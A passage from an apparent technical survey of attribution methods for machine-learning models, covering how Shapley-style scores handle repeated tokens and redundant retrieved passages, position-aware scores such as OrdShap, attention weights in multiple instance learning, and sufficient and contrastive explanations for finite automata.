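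Copies of a token affect the output when the text also contains other tokens. The toy model returns the share of words equal to "good", which is equivalent to an attention layer with equal weights. It returns 1 for both "good" and "good good", but 1/2 for "good cast" and 2/3 for "good good cast", because the second "good" reduces the weight on "cast".

Real transformers usually have information about each token's position. Many also read a special token at the start of the text, so even ten "good"s in a row aren't a sequence of identical tokens. The proof doesn't cover these models. Leemann and colleagues argue that counting copies would still be hard for them to learn, because later parts of the model would have to undo the averaging for a vast number of possible texts.

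To check, they made a dataset with a vocabulary of ten words, each with a fixed weight, and texts of about 15 words. The log-odds of a text's positive label were the sum of its words' weights, so the data followed an additive model. They trained three kinds of ordinary transformer (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2) on these data, with position information included. When they gave the models the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times, the outputs stayed almost constant. Adding layers didn't help. Simple fully connected networks learned the additive relation well.

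The experiment is better evidence about real models than the proof, though a text made of one repeated word is unlike the texts in the training data. Its result also depends on how the model handles filler. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a classifier that pads every text to a fixed length and lets the filler share the attention weights. Suppose such a model weights ten positions equally, with "good" contributing 1 and filler 0. One "good" then gives an output of 0.1 and three give 0.3, so the output depends on the number of copies. Models that block attention to filler lose this information.

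### One score or two per token

Leemann and colleagues conclude that additive scores can't accurately predict how a transformer will respond when tokens are removed. They read a token's score as a prediction of how much the output will fall if that token is removed. Redundant copies make such predictions fail for other models too. If a model outputs 1 when the input contains "good" and 0 otherwise, and the word appears twice, each copy gets a Shapley value of 1/2, but removing one copy leaves the output at 1.

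Their alternative is a surrogate model called SLALOM, which is a simple formula that imitates the transformer. It gives each distinct token t two numbers, a value v(t) and an importance s(t). For a text t₁, …, tₙ, it predicts

F = Σᵢ exp(s(tᵢ)) v(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

SLALOM gives each token two numbers, a value and an importance. The value is the output for a text that contains only that token, and the importance determines how much weight the token has when other tokens are present. All copies of a token share these numbers, but each copy appears separately in the sums, so SLALOM can describe a repeated word once and still predict the effect of deleting one copy.

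For example, suppose "good" has a value of 2 and a weight exp(s) of 1, while "weak" has a value of −2 and a weight of 3. The output for "good weak" is (2 − 6)/4 = −1. A second "good" raises the output to −0.4, and a third raises it to 0. Further copies bring it closer to 2 without reaching it. An additive score for "good" would imply the same increase for each copy.

Leemann and colleagues find these numbers in two ways. The faster method queries the model on random texts of two tokens. The more accurate one deletes a few tokens at a time from the text under study and fits the formula to the resulting outputs. In tests with up to ten random deletions, SLALOM's predictions had up to 70% less error than those of the closest competing method.

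SLALOM's advantage was smaller when the goal was only to rank tokens. In a test that deleted the top-ranked tokens from film reviews, SLALOM and SHAP had the same average result across the three transformers. Shapley values may therefore still identify the important words, even if adding them up gives poor predictions for shortened texts.

To rank tokens, Leemann and colleagues combine SLALOM's two numbers into one score, v(t) × exp(s(t)). This score can overstate the effect of removing a copy of a repeated token. Under the formula for F, slightly reducing a token's weight changes the output in proportion to (v(t) − F) × exp(s(t)). For the text "good good", F equals the value of "good", so this effect is zero even though the combined score is not.

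### Passages with the same content

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the language model's prompt. These passages often repeat the same information, but unlike repeated words, they may have no sentence in common.

Suppose either of two passages, A or B, is enough for the model to answer a question. If v is 1 when the model gives the answer and 0 otherwise, each passage has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the search returns A twice, each of the three passages has a Shapley value of 1/3. The two copies of A then receive 2/3 of the credit in total, and B's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither B nor the answer has changed. With k copies of A, B's Shapley value is 1/(k + 1).

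The Owen value divides credit among groups and then within them. If the analyst groups the two copies of A, each copy scores 1/4 and B's score is restored to 1/2. But the analyst has to supply the groups, because they can't be derived from the value function v alone. Any one of the three passages is enough, so swapping B with a copy of A leaves v unchanged. The correct grouping depends on whether B is an independent source, which the analyst can find out only from the documents.

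Someone might also put all three in one group because they state the same fact. That group would score 1. This is the clearest result for a user who wants to know which fact produced the answer, but it doesn't show a publisher how much of the credit belongs to B.

### Whether copies should lower a score

Shapley values can't guarantee that a passage's score stays the same when someone adds a copy of it, and neither can any other method that has both symmetry and efficiency. If A is the only passage and produces an output of 1, efficiency gives it a score of 1. If the output is still 1 after a copy is added, symmetry requires the two scores to be equal and efficiency requires them to total 1, so each passage scores 1/2.

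Different scores make different compromises:

| Score | A and B | A, a copy of A, and B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Owen value with the copies of A in one group | 1/2 each | 1/4 for each copy, 1/2 for B |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 each | 0 each |
| Output with the passage alone, v({i}) − v(∅) | 1 each | 1 each |

The last score never changes when copies are added, because it doesn't depend on any other passage. Its weakness is the opposite of the leave-one-out score's. If an answer requires two passages together, each scores 0 alone, while their leave-one-out scores are both 1.

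Some researchers want redundant features to score zero. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) ask which columns of a dataset a predictor could do without. Their example has three columns in a chain. X₁ is random, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus more noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus more noise. A predictor that has X₃ can ignore X₁ and X₂.

The columns X₁, X₂ and X₃ explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the variance of Y on their own, and a set of columns explains as much as its best member. X₁ therefore adds 1 unit if it is added first and nothing otherwise. Its Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is 1/3. The Shapley values of X₂ and X₃ are 5/6 and 11/6. X₁ and X₂ get positive scores although they are redundant given X₃.

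MinShap scores a feature by its smallest contribution across all orders of adding features, whereas the Shapley value takes the average. In the chain, X₁ and X₂ score 0 because they add nothing after X₃. X₃ scores 1, which is what it adds after X₂.

The method relies on null monotonicity, meaning that if a feature adds nothing to some set of features, it also adds nothing to any larger set that contains them. Under this condition, Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the set of all other features, that is, when its leave-one-out score is zero. MinShap is therefore designed to detect the same redundant features as a leave-one-out test. Its advantage is that it combines many noisy comparisons instead of relying on one.

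Zheng and Raskutti tested this on four simulated datasets, each with 20 columns and 3,000 rows. They repeated every simulation 100 times and measured how much the selected columns overlapped between runs, where 1 means every run selected the same columns. MinShap's overlap ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for the standard leave-one-out method. With 1,000 rows, trying more orders made MinShap miss more relevant columns, because a minimum over many noisy estimates is more likely to be close to zero.

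These datasets contained correlated columns but no exact copies, which are a harder case. MinShap gives both A and B a score of 0, so someone who discards every passage with a zero score loses the answer. Zheng and Raskutti define the features to keep as those that add something when all the others are already present. They note that this gives the smallest sufficient set only under assumptions that make that set unique. Here there are two smallest sets, {A} and {B}, and the definition selects neither passage.

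Null monotonicity can also fail on text. In "not bad", the word "not" may add nothing to a positive score by itself but a lot once "bad" is present. If so, its minimum contribution is 0, and MinShap would mark it as redundant even though removing it would reverse the prediction. Null monotonicity is more plausible when predicting an outcome from measured variables, the setting for which Zheng and Raskutti developed MinShap.

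The same disagreement arises when whole models share credit. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) considers two identical models, either of which alone gives a system its full score of 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although switching off either one would not lower the score. The paper instead proposes measuring the part of a model's behaviour that no weighted mixture of the other models can reproduce, which is zero for each of the identical models.

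An experiment in the same paper added a specialist to a strong model and its clone. The clone had a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one, but the new measure ranked the specialist above the clone. This supports You's argument that Shapley values suit sharing rewards but not finding models to remove. Like MinShap, the new measure marks both of two exact copies as replaceable, although the operator can remove only one.

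Others think a passage that supports an answer should keep its score even when the same information is available elsewhere. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) takes this position for facts that a model learned in training. This approach suits a user who wants to verify an answer, since two documents that confirm the same fact are both useful evidence. It is less suitable for deciding which documents to remove from a prompt.

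A single number can't serve all these purposes. If either of two passages is sufficient alone, each scores 1/2 when the credit is divided fairly, 0 when measured by the loss from removing only that passage, and 1 when measured by what it achieves alone. Reporting the last two scores together would at least show readers that the passages are substitutes.

### Clustering equivalent evidence

The most direct remedy for redundant passages is to find them before computing any scores and remove them together. Saha Roy, Schlotthauer and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, built this into RAGonite, a system that answers questions about a company's internal documents. It retrieves ten pieces of evidence for each question, which may be passages, lists, tables or single table rows, and explains the answer as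 follows:

1. It represents each piece of evidence as an embedding and clusters those that are very close together. The threshold usually produces clusters of at most two or three pieces.
2. It removes one cluster at a time and has a language model answer the question again, several times if necessary to average out random variation.
3. It measures how similar the new answers are to the original. A cluster's contribution is 1 minus the average similarity.
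4. It converts the contributions into percentages that add up to 100.

In one example, a cluster of three pieces received 67% of the credit and a cluster of two received 15%. These percentages exaggerate the differences between clusters. Saha Roy and colleagues added a parameter that widens the gaps because the unadjusted percentages can be almost equal. With their setting, a cluster whose contribution is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the percentage.

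They tested the explanations on 364 questions in English and German for which the search had found the right page. An explanation counted as correct if its top-scoring evidence came from that page. The simplest method in the comparison ranks evidence by its similarity to the answer, without removing anything.

| Where the answer was | Questions | Similarity to the answer | Removing single pieces | Removing clusters |
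|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 98 | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.806 |
| Lists | 123 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.821 |
| Tables | 143 | 0.755 | 0.762 | 0.776 |
| All | 364 | 0.772 | 0.791 | 0.799 |

Clustering raised the overall accuracy from 0.791 to 0.799, a difference of just three questions. It helped with lists and tables but lowered accuracy on passages by four questions, possibly because the documents include many near-duplicates, such as test reports for successive versions of the same software. Two passages may have nearly the same wording but report different results, and a cluster that contains both can't show which one the model used.

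The test is also a weak measure of how well clustering handles repeated content, because it checks only whether the top-scoring evidence came from the right page. If two copies on that page share the credit, the explanation may still count as correct. A more direct test would add a copy of a passage to the prompt and check whether the other scores change.

Passages can be redundant even when their wording differs. One passage may give a company's founding date and another its age, and either may be enough for the model to answer when the company started. Their embeddings may not be close enough to form a cluster, but an analyst can find such cases by removing pairs of passages. If removing both lowers the output much more than the sum of their leave-one-out scores, each was compensating for the other. Ten passages have only 45 pairs, so this is practical for a single answer, though it misses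 cases in which three passages all contain the fact.

### Passages that repeat what the model already knows

A passage can also be redundant because the model learned its content in training. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 without a passage and 0.9 with it, so the passage scores 0.8. A second model has learned the fact in training and gives the answer a probability of 0.85 without the passage and 0.9 with it. The passage then scores only 0.05, although it supports the answer just as well.

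Clustering can't solve this problem because, although an analyst can remove two copies of a passage together, removing text from a prompt doesn't remove knowledge from the model. Shapley values don't help either. The values of two redundant passages still add up to the full effect of the context, but here that effect is small.

Trinh and colleagues studied this by controlling what a model knew. They further trained three open language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on documents about cybersecurity. Their test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six segments of text as context. Three segments came from the documents used in the extra training and three from documents left out of it. They applied four attribution methods, including AttriBoT, to the models before and after this training.

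The rankings of the segments changed considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after training ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orders of six segments would score about 0.32 on average, so for some methods the two rankings had little in common. But further training can alter more than a model's knowledge of particular facts, so the new knowledge may not explain all of the change.

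Scores from three of the methods, which measure how the context affects the probability of the response, generally fell after the training. The fourth, TokenShapley, uses the model's internal representations, and its scores changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show where the model's information came from. For two of the methods, they labelled a segment as new information if it had more than an equal share of the total score, and as existing knowledge otherwise. For the other two, they compared the scores with how much of the response the model could produce without context. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing, so none of the methods could separate the two sources.

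This is strong evidence against using these scores in this way, but the model's internal workings may still contain a usable signal. The labels also record only where a segment came from, not how the model used it. A model trained on a document may still take the answer from the copy in its prompt.

The same experiments show how often segments repeat one another. On the largest model, before the extra training, the two segments that AttriBoT ranked highest provided 76% of the benefit of the full context alone. Removing those two lost only 7% of the benefit, because the other four could supply most of the same information. A test that only removes segments would therefore have made the top two look unimportant.

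Trinh and colleagues don't offer a way to separate the two sources, but their procedure includes a simple check. Before interpreting the scores, the analyst can ask the model the same question with no context. If the model still answers correctly, a low score for a passage doesn't mean the passage is irrelevant.

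## Position, order and inputs without order

A token's score combines the effects of what the token is and where it appears. If "good" scores low in the review "good but slow", the word may have little effect on the model's output in any position, or it may have a large effect only later in a sentence. Masking "good" can't show which is true, because it measures the word's effect only in its original position. Similarly, a test in a hospital record may predict a long stay because of what it measured or because it came late.

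### Separate scores for a word and its place

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, separate the two effects by moving features as well as removing them. Their value function depends on a set S of features and on a reordering σ of the whole input:

v(S, σ) = the model's output after putting all the features in the order σ and then masking those outside S

They rearrange the whole input before masking anything, so that every feature appears in every position equally often. If they rearranged only the kept features, S, a feature kept alone would always stay in its original position.

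For each feature i and position ℓ, OrdShap then calculates

γ(i, ℓ) = average, over all reorderings σ that put i at position ℓ, of the Shapley value of i under v(·, σ)

This gives a table with a row for each feature and a column for each position. A feature's value importance is the average of its row, and its position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row. A positive slope means that the feature adds more to the output when it comes later.

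Suppose a model returns 1 if "good" appears somewhere after "but", and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for "slow but good" and 0 for "good but slow". In "good but slow", every word has a Shapley value of 0 because the model returns 0 whichever words are masked.

OrdShap evaluates all six orders of the three words. When "good" is third, "but" always comes before it. "Good" then adds 1 whenever "but" is already in the set, which has a Shapley weight of 1/2, so its score is 1/2. When "good" is second, "but" comes before it in only half of the orders, so the score falls to 1/4.

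| Word | In 1st place | In 2nd place | In 3rd place | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/4 |
| "but" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| "slow" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model relies equally on "good" and "but", and its output is higher when "but" comes early and "good" comes late. The ordinary Shapley values for "good but slow" did not show either fact.

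However, "slow but good" has the same table, since it contains the same words and OrdShap tries every order of them. The value importances add up to 1/2, the average output over the six orders, which is not the output for either review. OrdShap therefore describes how the model treats these words in general. Dividing up the prediction for one review as written still requires ordinary scores.

Value importance is based on the theory of games in which the payoff depends on the order of the players as well as on who takes part. Estela Sanchez and Gustavo Bergantiños defined a version of the Shapley value for such games in 1997. Hill and colleagues prove that value importance is the Sanchez-Bergantiños value of a game derived from v(S, σ), and that it satisfies adapted forms of the Shapley axioms. Value importance also equals the ordinary Shapley value of v(S, σ) averaged over all reorderings.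 The axioms don't cover position importance, which can miss nonlinear patterns. For example, a word that matters at the start and end of a text but not in the middle can have a slope of zero, though its full row would show the pattern.

Reordering makes exact calculation even harder than for ordinary Shapley values. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 3,628,800 orders, or about 3.7 billion combinations. Hill and colleagues offer two estimators:

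- The sampling estimator takes one feature at a time, draws random reorderings and random sets, and records the feature's marginal contribution in the column for the position where it landed. This fills in the whole table.
- The least-squares estimator runs the model on random combinations of sets and reorderings and fits every feature's two summary numbers to the same outputs. It first finds the value importances from outputs averaged over reorderings, then fits the position importances to what remains.

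For one of the hospital models, the sampling estimator took about 23 minutes per patient and the least-squares estimator took 27 seconds. KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating Shapley values, took 0.7 seconds.

### Tests on artificial sequences, hospital records and reviews

Hill and colleagues first tested OrdShap on sequences of ten artificial tokens, where they knew the right answer. The model adds up a value for each token. Token C always adds 2, while token B adds 0.1 × i² at position i. B therefore adds 1.6 in fourth place and 2.5 in fifth, so its ordinary score near the middle of a sequence is close to C's. B averages 3.85 over all ten positions and gains about 1.1 per position, whereas C stays at 2. OrdShap's two numbers separated all seven kinds of token in the data, and the ordinary methods did not. The test is easier than real language because a token's value never depends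 on its neighbours.

The hospital data came from two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. Each record lists codes for tests, drugs and infusions. Hill and colleagues trained BERT models on the first 12 hours of these records to predict death or a stay of at least three days. They also used a model that classifies film reviews, with sentences as features.

Position importance was tested by moving features with negative scores towards the start and those with positive scores towards the end. If the scores are right, the probability of the predicted class should rise. The table gives the area under the curve of this probability as more features are moved, averaged over 200 inputs.

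| Model | OrdShap | Best other method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The other methods aren't meant to show where a feature should go, so beating them shows little. The comparison with random scores is more useful. The gap is wide on eICU but almost disappears on film reviews, probably because the film-review model depends little on sentence order.

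The evidence for value importance is weaker. Hill and colleagues kept only the top-scoring features, shuffled the result and checked whether the prediction held. OrdShap came first on all five models, but its lead of 0.001 to 0.007 was smaller than the standard errors of 0.010 to 0.013. When they masked the top features instead, OrdShap led on the four hospital models, but KernelSHAP did better on film reviews.

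In one patient's record, KernelSHAP gave a high score to a bedside glucose test, which is routine and indicates little about how ill someone is. OrdShap's split helped explain the score by tracing most of this importance to the test's position late in the record.

The main objection to OrdShap is that many reorderings are not valid inputs. A record in which a drug comes before the test that led a doctor to prescribe it may never occur, and shuffled words rarely make a sentence. The scores then depend on the model's output for strange inputs, which is also the usual objection to removal rules. Moving whole sentences, as in the film reviews, reduces the problem. Hill and colleagues also describe an extension for records that group codes into visits, which treats a code's position as the time of its visit and ignores its place within the visit. But the extension still shuffles codes freely between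 visits, so the model still receives the same kind of invalid records.

### Methods that favour certain positions or tokens

An attribution method may favour the start of a text, so high scores there don't always mean that the model relies on it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on data with nothing to learn. They filled short texts with random tokens, such as commas and full stops, and labelled the texts at random. They then trained BERT and the more recent ModernBERT on these texts, with ten random seeds each. The models did no better than chance.

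For each of 1,000 test texts, they recorded which token got the highest score from each of six attribution methods. Without any bias, the top token should appear equally often at each position, and no symbol should come out on top more often than its frequency in the data explains. Kamp and colleagues measured bias as the distance between the observed and the unbiased distribution, from 0 for no bias to 1 for the maximum. These are the averages over the six methods:

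| Tokens in the texts | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Commas and full stops | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many punctuation marks, each used once | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT generally had less position bias and more lexical bias (a preference for certain tokens), so the newer model was not simply better.

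The methods also differed widely on the same models, so the models alone can't explain the gap. For ModernBERT on commas and full stops, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.66, with a strong preference for the first token, while LIME had a bias of 0.07. But the two methods measure different things. The gradient may correctly show that the output is most sensitive to tiny changes in the first token, but it is a mistake to read the top-scoring token as the most important word.

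Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that disagreed most with the others had the highest position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset. They take this as a sign that outlying explanations are less reliable. But the pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are nearly unbiased, the most biased one will also be the furthest from the rest.

For a more realistic test, they trained the models to recognise statements about causes. Each text contained three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six orders. If one sentence dominates the prediction, the top token should stay in that sentence wherever it appears. Both models classified the texts almost perfectly, and the biases were much smaller than on random data. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the bias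 ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with a version of SHAP. So the large biases on random data don't carry over directly to models that have learned their task. The study covers only the top token and two fairly small classifiers, but anyone can repeat the reordering check on texts whose sentence order shouldn't matter.

### Inputs without an order

In some inputs the order never matters. The cells in a blood sample form a set, and a computer stores them as a list only because it has to store them somehow. A model is permutation-invariant if its output is the same for every order of the list:

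f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n)) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) for every reordering π

Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *On permutation-invariant neural networks*, survey models built to have this property. The best known, Deep Sets, applies the same small network φ to every element, adds up the results, and passes the total to another network ρ:

f(S) = ρ(Σ over x in S of φ(x))

When an input has no order, the natural feature is the element. A cell's position in the file carries no meaning, so a cell that moves from third place to first must keep its score. Shapley values and leave-one-out scores meet this condition whenever the model is permutation-invariant and the removal rule treats all elements alike, because v(S) then depends only on which elements remain. Estimates from random samples meet it only approximately.

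Any method that meets this condition, not only Shapley values, must then give identical elements equal scores. Swapping two identical elements should swap their scores, but it also leaves the list, and therefore the scores, unchanged.

The same argument reveals a problem for models that output a set. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that if reordering a function's inputs always reorders its outputs in the same way, the function can never turn [a, a] into [c, d] when c and d differ. *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2021) avoids this problem by proposing a looser rule that lets equal inputs have different outputs in an arbitrary order. Attribution scores don't need this freedom, because nothing in the input distinguishes the copies, but a method that selects just one of two copies as the evidence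 does.

Language models read a set as text, which puts its items in a particular order. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) describes how a model may change its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options appear in a different order. When this happens, an option's score depends partly on its place in the list. Averaging the outputs over all orders removes this dependence, and value importance in OrdShap is the Shapley value of such an average. But the average requires running the model on every order, and five options have 120 orders. Egressy and Stühmer instead change the model. They number the tokens of every option from the same starting point and block attention between options, and they prove that the order can no longer affect the output. The changed model needs further training, so its scores don't explain the original one.

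### Scores for the elements of a bag

Most experiments on sets of examples date from 2022 or earlier and use small networks. They belong to multiple instance learning, in which a model learns from bags. A bag is an unordered collection that may contain repeated elements and has a single label. For example, a pathologist might label a tissue slide as cancerous without marking which of its hundreds of patches show the cancer.

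Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, ask which elements of a bag decided its label and which class each one supports. They start with three simple scores for each element. Single is the model's output for a bag containing only that element, One Removed is the leave-one-out score, and Combined is the average of the two.

These scores assume that elements don't interact. Take a bag with one decisive element of type P, one of type Q and some irrelevant elements, which always score 0. The scores of the P and Q elements depend on the rule that the model follows:

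| The model returns 1 if the bag contains | Single | One Removed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| both P and Q | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| exactly one of P and Q | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the Combined score and the Shapley value are both 0 for the two decisive elements, which makes these elements look irrelevant. Single and One Removed show the conflict only if the analyst reports them separately.

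To deal with interactions, Early and colleagues propose MILLI, a version of LIME for bags that first ranks the elements by their Single scores. MILLI weights each sample by the ranks of the elements that remain, rather than by how much is missing as LIME does, because removing one decisive patch can change the label while removing a hundred irrelevant ones may have no effect. The ranks also determine how likely each element is to appear in a sample. A linear function still can't express the "exactly one" rule. If every element has a 50% chance of staying and all samples count equally, P and Q again get coefficients of 0.

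Early and colleagues tested their methods on seven datasets and four types of model. In the best case, the methods identified important elements 30% more accurately than explanations built into particular models.

Deleting elements from a bag only partly avoids the unrealistic inputs that other removal rules produce, because a model trained on bags of several hundred elements may never have seen a bag with only one.

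### Attention weights as element scores

Many models for bags use attention, and their weights look like ready-made scores. The model computes a vector zₘ for each element and averages these vectors with attention weights aₘ:

Z = Σₘ aₘzₘ

The weights follow the elements when the order changes, and identical elements get equal weights. But these conditions don't guarantee that the weights show how much each element affected the prediction. An element can have a large weight even if its vector hardly affects the prediction. A weight is also the same for every class, so it can't show which class an element supports.

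Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, measured how well attention identifies the decisive elements. They built bags of 250 elements from simulated vectors, images of handwritten digits, and protein measurements of single tumour cells. Each model had to learn one of three rules: the bag contains a decisive element, it contains both of two types, or it contains exactly one of the two types. They trained the models using only a label for each bag, but knew which elements were decisive.

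They measure the probability that a decisive element gets a larger weight than an irrelevant one, so 0.5 means guessing. For each task, they took the five most accurate network designs and trained each one 100 times. The numbers in brackets are how many designs often failed, meaning that at least 10% of the design's trained networks scored below 0.65.

| Rule | Simulated vectors | Digits | Tumour cells |
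|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive element | 0.75 (1 of 5) | 0.80 (0 of 5) | 0.76 (1 of 5) |
| Both types | 0.59 (5 of 5) | 0.69 (2 of 5) | 0.75 (3 of 5) |
| Exactly one type | 0.72 (5 of 5) | 0.84 (2 of 5) | 0.77 (3 of 5) |

Attention was usually somewhat informative, but it often failed in 22 of the 45 designs, and accuracy was a poor indicator of these failures. On the simplest task with simulated vectors, every network classified the validation bags perfectly, but some had good attention weights and others had poor ones. The networks with poor weights spread their attention almost evenly over most elements. A network can do this and still classify well if the vectors zₘ contain the information needed for classification, especially when about half of the elements in a positive bag are decisive, as they were here.

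With so many decisive elements, a network could also justifiably rely on just a few of them, and it would score worse on the measure for ignoring the rest. This doesn't justify the poor networks' results, because the few elements they relied on were not always decisive.

Haab and colleagues suggest combining the attention weights of 20 networks. When the networks had different designs, this eliminated poor explanations in seven of the nine tasks. In the hardest task, the share of poor explanations fell from 69% to 15%. But the combined weights describe the group of networks, so they are less useful for explaining the one network in use.

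### Records with branches

Many records are bags inside bags. A network scan may list devices, each with a list of services, each with a port number and a protocol. Programs often store such records as JSON, a text format of nested lists and named fields. *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data* (Pevný, Lisý and colleagues, 2022) explains models that read these records directly. These models turn the innermost values into vectors, then combine the vectors in each list or group of fields, level by level, up to the top of the record.

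The features are branches. Removing "services" removes every port and protocol below it, so an analyst can't keep a port number without the list that contains it. For a "services" list with two entries, each with a port and a protocol, this reduces the sets to consider from all 128 subsets of the seven nodes to the 26 that are possible records. The removal rule is part of the model, which learns during training what to substitute for a missing branch.

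The nested structure also provides some of the columns that text lacks. Every port number has the same path through the record, so an analyst can compare the scores of ports across devices. But many features can share a path. In one of Pevný and colleagues' datasets, 57,906 records contain 281,555 service entries, all with the same path.

Their explanation is the smallest part of the record that still gets the same classification. In one example, a record with dozens of fields describes an audio device, and the manufacturer's name, "Sonos, Inc.", could be enough to classify it. The search has two stages:

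1. Rank all the branches by importance, using gradients or Banzhaf values, for example. The method estimates Banzhaf values by removing branches at random many times and comparing the average output with and without each branch.
2. Use the ranking to search for a small set of branches that keeps the model's confidence above a threshold.

Removing a branch also removes everything below it, so the first-stage scores overlap and a branch's score can't meaningfully be added to those of its parts. Pevný and colleagues also tried Shapley values and found a negligible difference. Their approach was about ten times faster than GNN Explainer, a method for models that take graphs as input, and gave better explanations. Speed matters because a single record of a malicious program's behaviour can take up hundreds of megabytes.

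The two stages treat repeated entries differently. Suppose a record lists the same entry twice and either copy is enough for the classification. The exact Banzhaf values of the two copies are equal, but the smallest sufficient part of the record contains only one copy, chosen arbitrarily.

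## Explanations given as sets of positions

An explanation can name a set of features that was enough for the decision, instead of scoring every feature. Pevný and colleagues explain nested records this way, but they test each set only by filling in the rest of the record with the substitutes that the model learned for missing branches, so other values there might have changed the classification. When the input is a word over a known alphabet, an analyst can ask for a stronger explanation, a set of positions that determines the decision whatever letters appear in the other positions.

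### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Take a word w with n symbols and a model that accepts or rejects it. A sufficient set, also called an abductive explanation, is a set S of positions with two properties:

- the model gives the same decision for every word of length n that matches w at the positions in S
- no smaller set inside S has the first property.

A set C of positions is a contrastive set if at least one word that differs from w only at positions in C gets the other decision, and no proper subset of C has this property.

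Suppose a model accepts reviews that contain both "very" and "good", and a review has five copies of "very" and one of "good". The review has five sufficient sets, each made up of "good" and one copy of "very". Its two contrastive sets are "good" alone and all five copies of "very" together. Anchors left "very" out of its explanation of such a review, but a sufficient set has to include one copy because its guarantee also covers the unlikely case in which all five change.

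Every sufficient set shares at least one position with every contrastive set. If a sufficient set S and a contrastive set C had no position in common, changing only the symbols in C could change the decision, which contradicts the guarantee that keeping S fixed preserves it. The sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive set, and the same is true with the two kinds swapped. A complete list of one kind therefore determines the other.

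### Explaining a finite automaton

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies these definitions to finite automata, which programs use to search text and screen network traffic. An automaton has a limited number of states and reads a word one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine which state it enters next. It accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise.

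Anyone can trace an automaton's path through a word, but the trace can miss a smaller set of positions that explains the result. In one example, an automaton accepts "bbbbb". It reaches an accepting state after two symbols and stays there, so the trace points to the first two b's. Fixing those two guarantees acceptance, but so does fixing only the third b, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in the middle. The trace can't show this because it follows only one word.

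Another example is an automaton over the letters a to z that accepts four kinds of word:

- "abc" followed by one or more d's
- "ab", then any letter from c to z, then one or more e's
- "b", then one or more c's, then "da"
- "b" followed by one or more c's.

It rejects "accc". One sufficient set is {1, 2}, because no accepted word starts with "ac". The other is {1, 4}, because no accepted word starts with "a" and ends with "c". The contrastive sets are {1}, since "bccc" is accepted, and {2, 4}, since "abcd" is accepted. The third position appears in none of these sets, although it holds the same letter as the second and fourth.

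### What may replace a freed symbol

So far, each freed symbol has been replaced by exactly one other symbol, so the length stays fixed. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also allow two more permissive rules. Under the first, a freed symbol may become any non-empty string. Under the second, it may become any string, including the empty string, so symbols can be deleted as well as inserted.

The choice of what can replace a freed letter determines whether the explanation holds only for words of the same length. Suppose an automaton accepts every word of even length, and the input has four letters. If the length is fixed, the empty set is sufficient, because the automaton accepts all four-letter words. If a freed letter can become any non-empty string, freeing even one letter can make the length odd, so the only sufficient set contains all four positions. Both answers are correct, but neither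 shows that the automaton accepts the word because its length is even.

A more permissive rule allows more words, so it is harder to guarantee the decision. A set that guarantees the decision under a permissive rule also guarantees it under a stricter one, where a smaller subset may be enough. For example, the automaton with four kinds of accepted word rejects "ceccd". With the length fixed, {2} is sufficient because no accepted five-letter word has e in second place. If freed letters can become longer strings, {2} is no longer sufficient, because the first c can become "ab" and the last three letters can become e's, which gives the accepted word "abeeee". The set {2, 3} is sufficient under this rule because no accepted word contains "ec".

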